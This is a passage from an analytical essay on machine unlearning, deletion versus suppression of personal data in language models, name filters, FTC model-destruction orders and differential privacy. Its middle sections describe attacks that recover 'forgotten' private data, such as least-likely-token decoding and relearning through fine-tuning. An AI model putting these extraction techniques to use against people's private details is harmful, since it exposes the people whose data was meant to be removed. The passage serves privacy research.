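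Unlearning is harder to test on real people. Jin and colleagues chose 200 famous people and wrote 13,131 questions about them, plus 11,379 about related people and things, mostly found through links on their Wikipedia pages. After unlearning, models that failed ordinary questions often still filled in blanks correctly or answered trick prompts, such as a request to play a role. They also lost some knowledge of the related people, and removing many people at once could make a model collapse. Nobody is going to retrain a model like Llama 3 without the data about these people, so this benchmark has no reference model, and Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of suppression.

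These results date from 2024, and methods have improved since. *BLADE* (2026) reports removing two TOFU authors from a model with three billion weights, with a combined score for forgetting and keeping of 0.970, where 1 is perfect. The best rival scored 0.828. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that scores from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers choose their own models, data and measures. This is less of a concern for the gap between *BLADE* and its rival, since both scores come from the same table.

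### Whether the information is really gone

Unlearning a fact by raising the model's error on it can leave a clue to the fact. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained models on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and insurance numbers of 400 invented people, then applied five unlearning methods. After one of them, the model answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then restricted its choices to letters and digits, and at each step took the character it rated *least* likely. This recovered about 97% of the missing postcodes. Unlearning had moved the right characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top.

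They did the same to a control model that had never seen the postcodes, and recovered nothing. They also tested a model trained to say "I don't know" about birth years. Its error on their scale fell from 0.82 to 0.03 when they allowed it only digits that could form a plausible year. One method, negative preference optimisation, held up better, though a wider search still found traces.

The postcode test covered only five people, so the 97% is a rough figure. The attack also requires the weights, the question and the format of the answer, but someone who has downloaded a model and wants Marrack's phone number has all three.

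Other researchers recover forgotten material by training the model a little more. *BLUR* (2025) reports that further training on harmless data only loosely related to the topic can partly undo unlearning. A company might do this by accident while adapting the model for its own use. *BLADE* also becomes less effective when someone retrains the model on the forgotten material. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared three methods after ten rounds of such training. On a measure of how much an attacker can extract, one method returned to 0.999, another to 0.820 and the paper's own to 0.752.

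These last results are less bad for Marrack than they sound, because attackers who train a model on the forgotten material must already have it. Someone who has her phone number does not need to get it back from a model. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that attackers recover far less without the forgotten material. A better test would train the model on some of the forgotten facts about her and check whether others return.

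Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, used a test of this sort, training the model further on some of the material and asking questions about different material. They also investigated why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They found that the strongest patterns in a model's activations on the text to forget are ones it also uses for other text. For passages about dangerous viruses, the strong patterns corresponded to words like "virus" and "the", and only weaker ones to details such as a particular strain. The usual unlearning methods mainly change the strong patterns, which damages the model's general ability, and further training easily repairs those patterns.

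*RepSelect* scales down each change to the weights along the 512 strongest patterns. It keeps λ_min / λᵢ of the change along each pattern, where λᵢ is that pattern's strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. For a pattern ten times as strong as the weakest, it keeps a tenth of the change along it. The rest of the change goes into the details.

They tested this method on three models and five datasets, including facts about real people from Jin and colleagues' benchmark. After ten rounds of further training, the probability of the right answer was still down by 4 to 40 times as much as with the best of five rival methods, while scores on a general knowledge test stayed within one or two points of the original. These results are among the best so far, but even 40 times a very small drop may leave some of the information in the model. The tests also had no reference model,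 and the people were famous.

The evidence for images is also mixed. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an unlearning method for models that take images as well as text. After further training on 20% of the forgotten images, accuracy on questions about them rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. But *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that image classifiers may still group a removed person's pictures together, so a few examples can be enough to restore recognition.

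### Filters and refused names

A company can block a person's name from a model's output without changing the weights. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who ChatGPT had falsely said went to prison for bribery.

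A block on a name is quick and easy to add, and it would have stopped that falsehood from reaching anyone who used the full name. It also affects everyone else called Brian Hood, and anybody who wants help with a letter to one of them. If OpenAI blocked "Hilda Marrack", she could not use ChatGPT to write an invoice with her own name on it. Someone who asked about "the bookkeeper in the planning dispute" might still get an answer about her. A refusal may even draw attention to her by making people wonder what she wanted to hide.

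Subtler forms of suppression can look like removal. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a p-value of 0.99 on TOFU's two-author test, meaning the test could not distinguish the result from the reference model. The method trains a second model to remember the two authors, then subtracts a multiple of that model's score for each possible next token from the original model's score. The combination behaves as if it had never been trained on them. But the original weights still hold everything they did before, and the company now also has a second model trained to remember the people it is supposed to forget.

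To suppress information about a person, a company often has to keep some information about them. A filter for Marrack's phone number needs the number or some coded form of it. Lee and colleagues' system needs an embedding of each protected voice. Penhale can't insist that a company keep no embedding of his voice and also that it recognise his voice in order to block it.

### Choosing between deletion and suppression

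A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers could block Marrack's phone number without blocking her name. Together with a rule against speculating about private people's health, this would resolve most of her complaints, even when the chatbot finds her pages on the web.

If the developer publishes the weights, the filter isn't included, so the number has to be removed from the weights or kept out of them from the start. Maini and colleagues were optimistic that a model could forget someone who appears only a few times in its training data without much harm to the rest of the model. Hu and colleagues' postcodes are a reason for caution because, like the number, they were short, exact details about obscure people.

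Penhale should ask a company to delete any embedding that it made to imitate him. For the general speech model he needs suppression, because retraining it without his recordings would hardly affect its ability to clone him. If the developer plans to make the weights public, it would have to suppress his voice by changing them before release, as Kim and colleagues did. It could probably do this for a few people, but not yet for every actor who asks. Kim and colleagues also worry that the system might stop working for people whose voices resemble a blocked one.

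The remedy Tulloch needs depends on what she objects to. A filter that compares each answer with her novels would stop most copying on a company's own service. If she claims that the weights contain an unlawful copy, which the Munich court's reasoning supports, only removing the copy would be enough. Neither a filter nor removal would stop the model from imitating her prose for a user who pastes in a chapter.

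Dorian, whom anonymous posters falsely accused of fraud, has the most urgent complaint. He needs a filter today, even a clumsy one, and could reasonably ask the developer to leave the posts out of the training data for its next model.

### Orders to destroy a model

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition without properly telling them. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented, and any face recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected about children without their parents' permission. European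 data protection authorities can also order the deletion of a model, according to the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, but they must consider whether that is proportionate.

These orders take away what the company gained by breaking the rules, so that it can't delete the photographs and keep the profit. They don't depend on whether anyone can extract a face or a child's weight from the model. They therefore fit the case of the patient whose stolen medical records went into a model better than the EU's definition of personal data does. Both American cases ended in settlements, though, so they are weak evidence of what a court would order if a developer contested the case.

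Destroying a general model over Marrack's four pages seems far out of proportion. They are a tiny part of its training data, and many people who have done her no harm rely on such models. Everalbum's models, by contrast, were built from the photographs it had misused. The case for deleting a general model is stronger if the developer took millions of clinic files, and a rule that such models are always too valuable to delete would encourage developers to collect data first and ask permission later.

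It is also weaker when the remedy is retraining. According to Staufer, Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links. If an AI developer received a tenth as many and retrained once a year at a cost of $50 million, each request would cost about $890. Developers train new models anyway, so leaving the four pages out of the next one would cost much less. A duty to suppress the information now and exclude it from the next model is much easier to defend than a duty to delete it at once, though it would not affect copies of published weights.

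### Ought implies can

People have no duty to forget what they can't forget, because "ought implies can". The same principle might excuse a developer. If no method reliably removes a person from finished weights, the developer would have no duty to remove Marrack, and she would have no claim to removal.

If only the developer holds the weights, removing a person is possible but expensive, because the developer can retrain the model without her data. The cost may be a good reason not to retrain, but we have to weigh it against her interest. It would be a weaker reason for refusing the patient whose records were stolen than for refusing someone who dislikes a true sentence about a planning dispute.

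For published weights, removal is impossible because nobody can reach all the copies, but the developer brought this about. A man who borrows money and gambles it away can't repay his debt, but he should have kept enough to pay, and he still owes his creditor whatever he can manage. Nolte and colleagues make a similar legal argument, that the GDPR still applies when compliance is practically difficult and that it requires developers to build in data protection from the beginning.

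The duty then falls before training. It can't be a duty to leave out Marrack in particular, because the developer had never heard of her. It could be a duty to strip phone numbers from web pages, remove duplicates, keep records of which pages went in, and test for memorised details before publishing anything. KC and colleagues list removing duplicates among the ways to make extraction less likely, along with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one page can affect the model. In its usual form, it guarantees for every possible outcome that

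Pr(outcome with the page) ≤ e^ε × Pr(outcome without the page) + δ,

and the same with the two sides swapped. Small values of ε and δ mean strong protection. Suppose a model trained without the council minutes would hit on Marrack's number by luck once in ten billion attempts. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a model trained on the minutes would produce it at most about 2.7 times in ten billion. Unlearning would then have almost nothing left to do. If a fact appears on 1,000 pages, the factor grows to e¹⁰⁰⁰ and the guarantee is empty, so the model could still learn a president's birthday. This is roughly the distinction one would want between a private person and a public one. It works by adding random noise during training, however, and the noise makes the model less capable.

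The gambler owed the money before he lost it, and the reply to the developer likewise works only if the person already had a claim. If Marrack has no claim against a model learning that she spoke at a public meeting, the developer had no duty to keep that fact removable, so it wrongs nobody by making removal impossible. Her phone number is different because it is useful mainly to people who want to bother her, and the developer could have removed it with a simple search of the training data.
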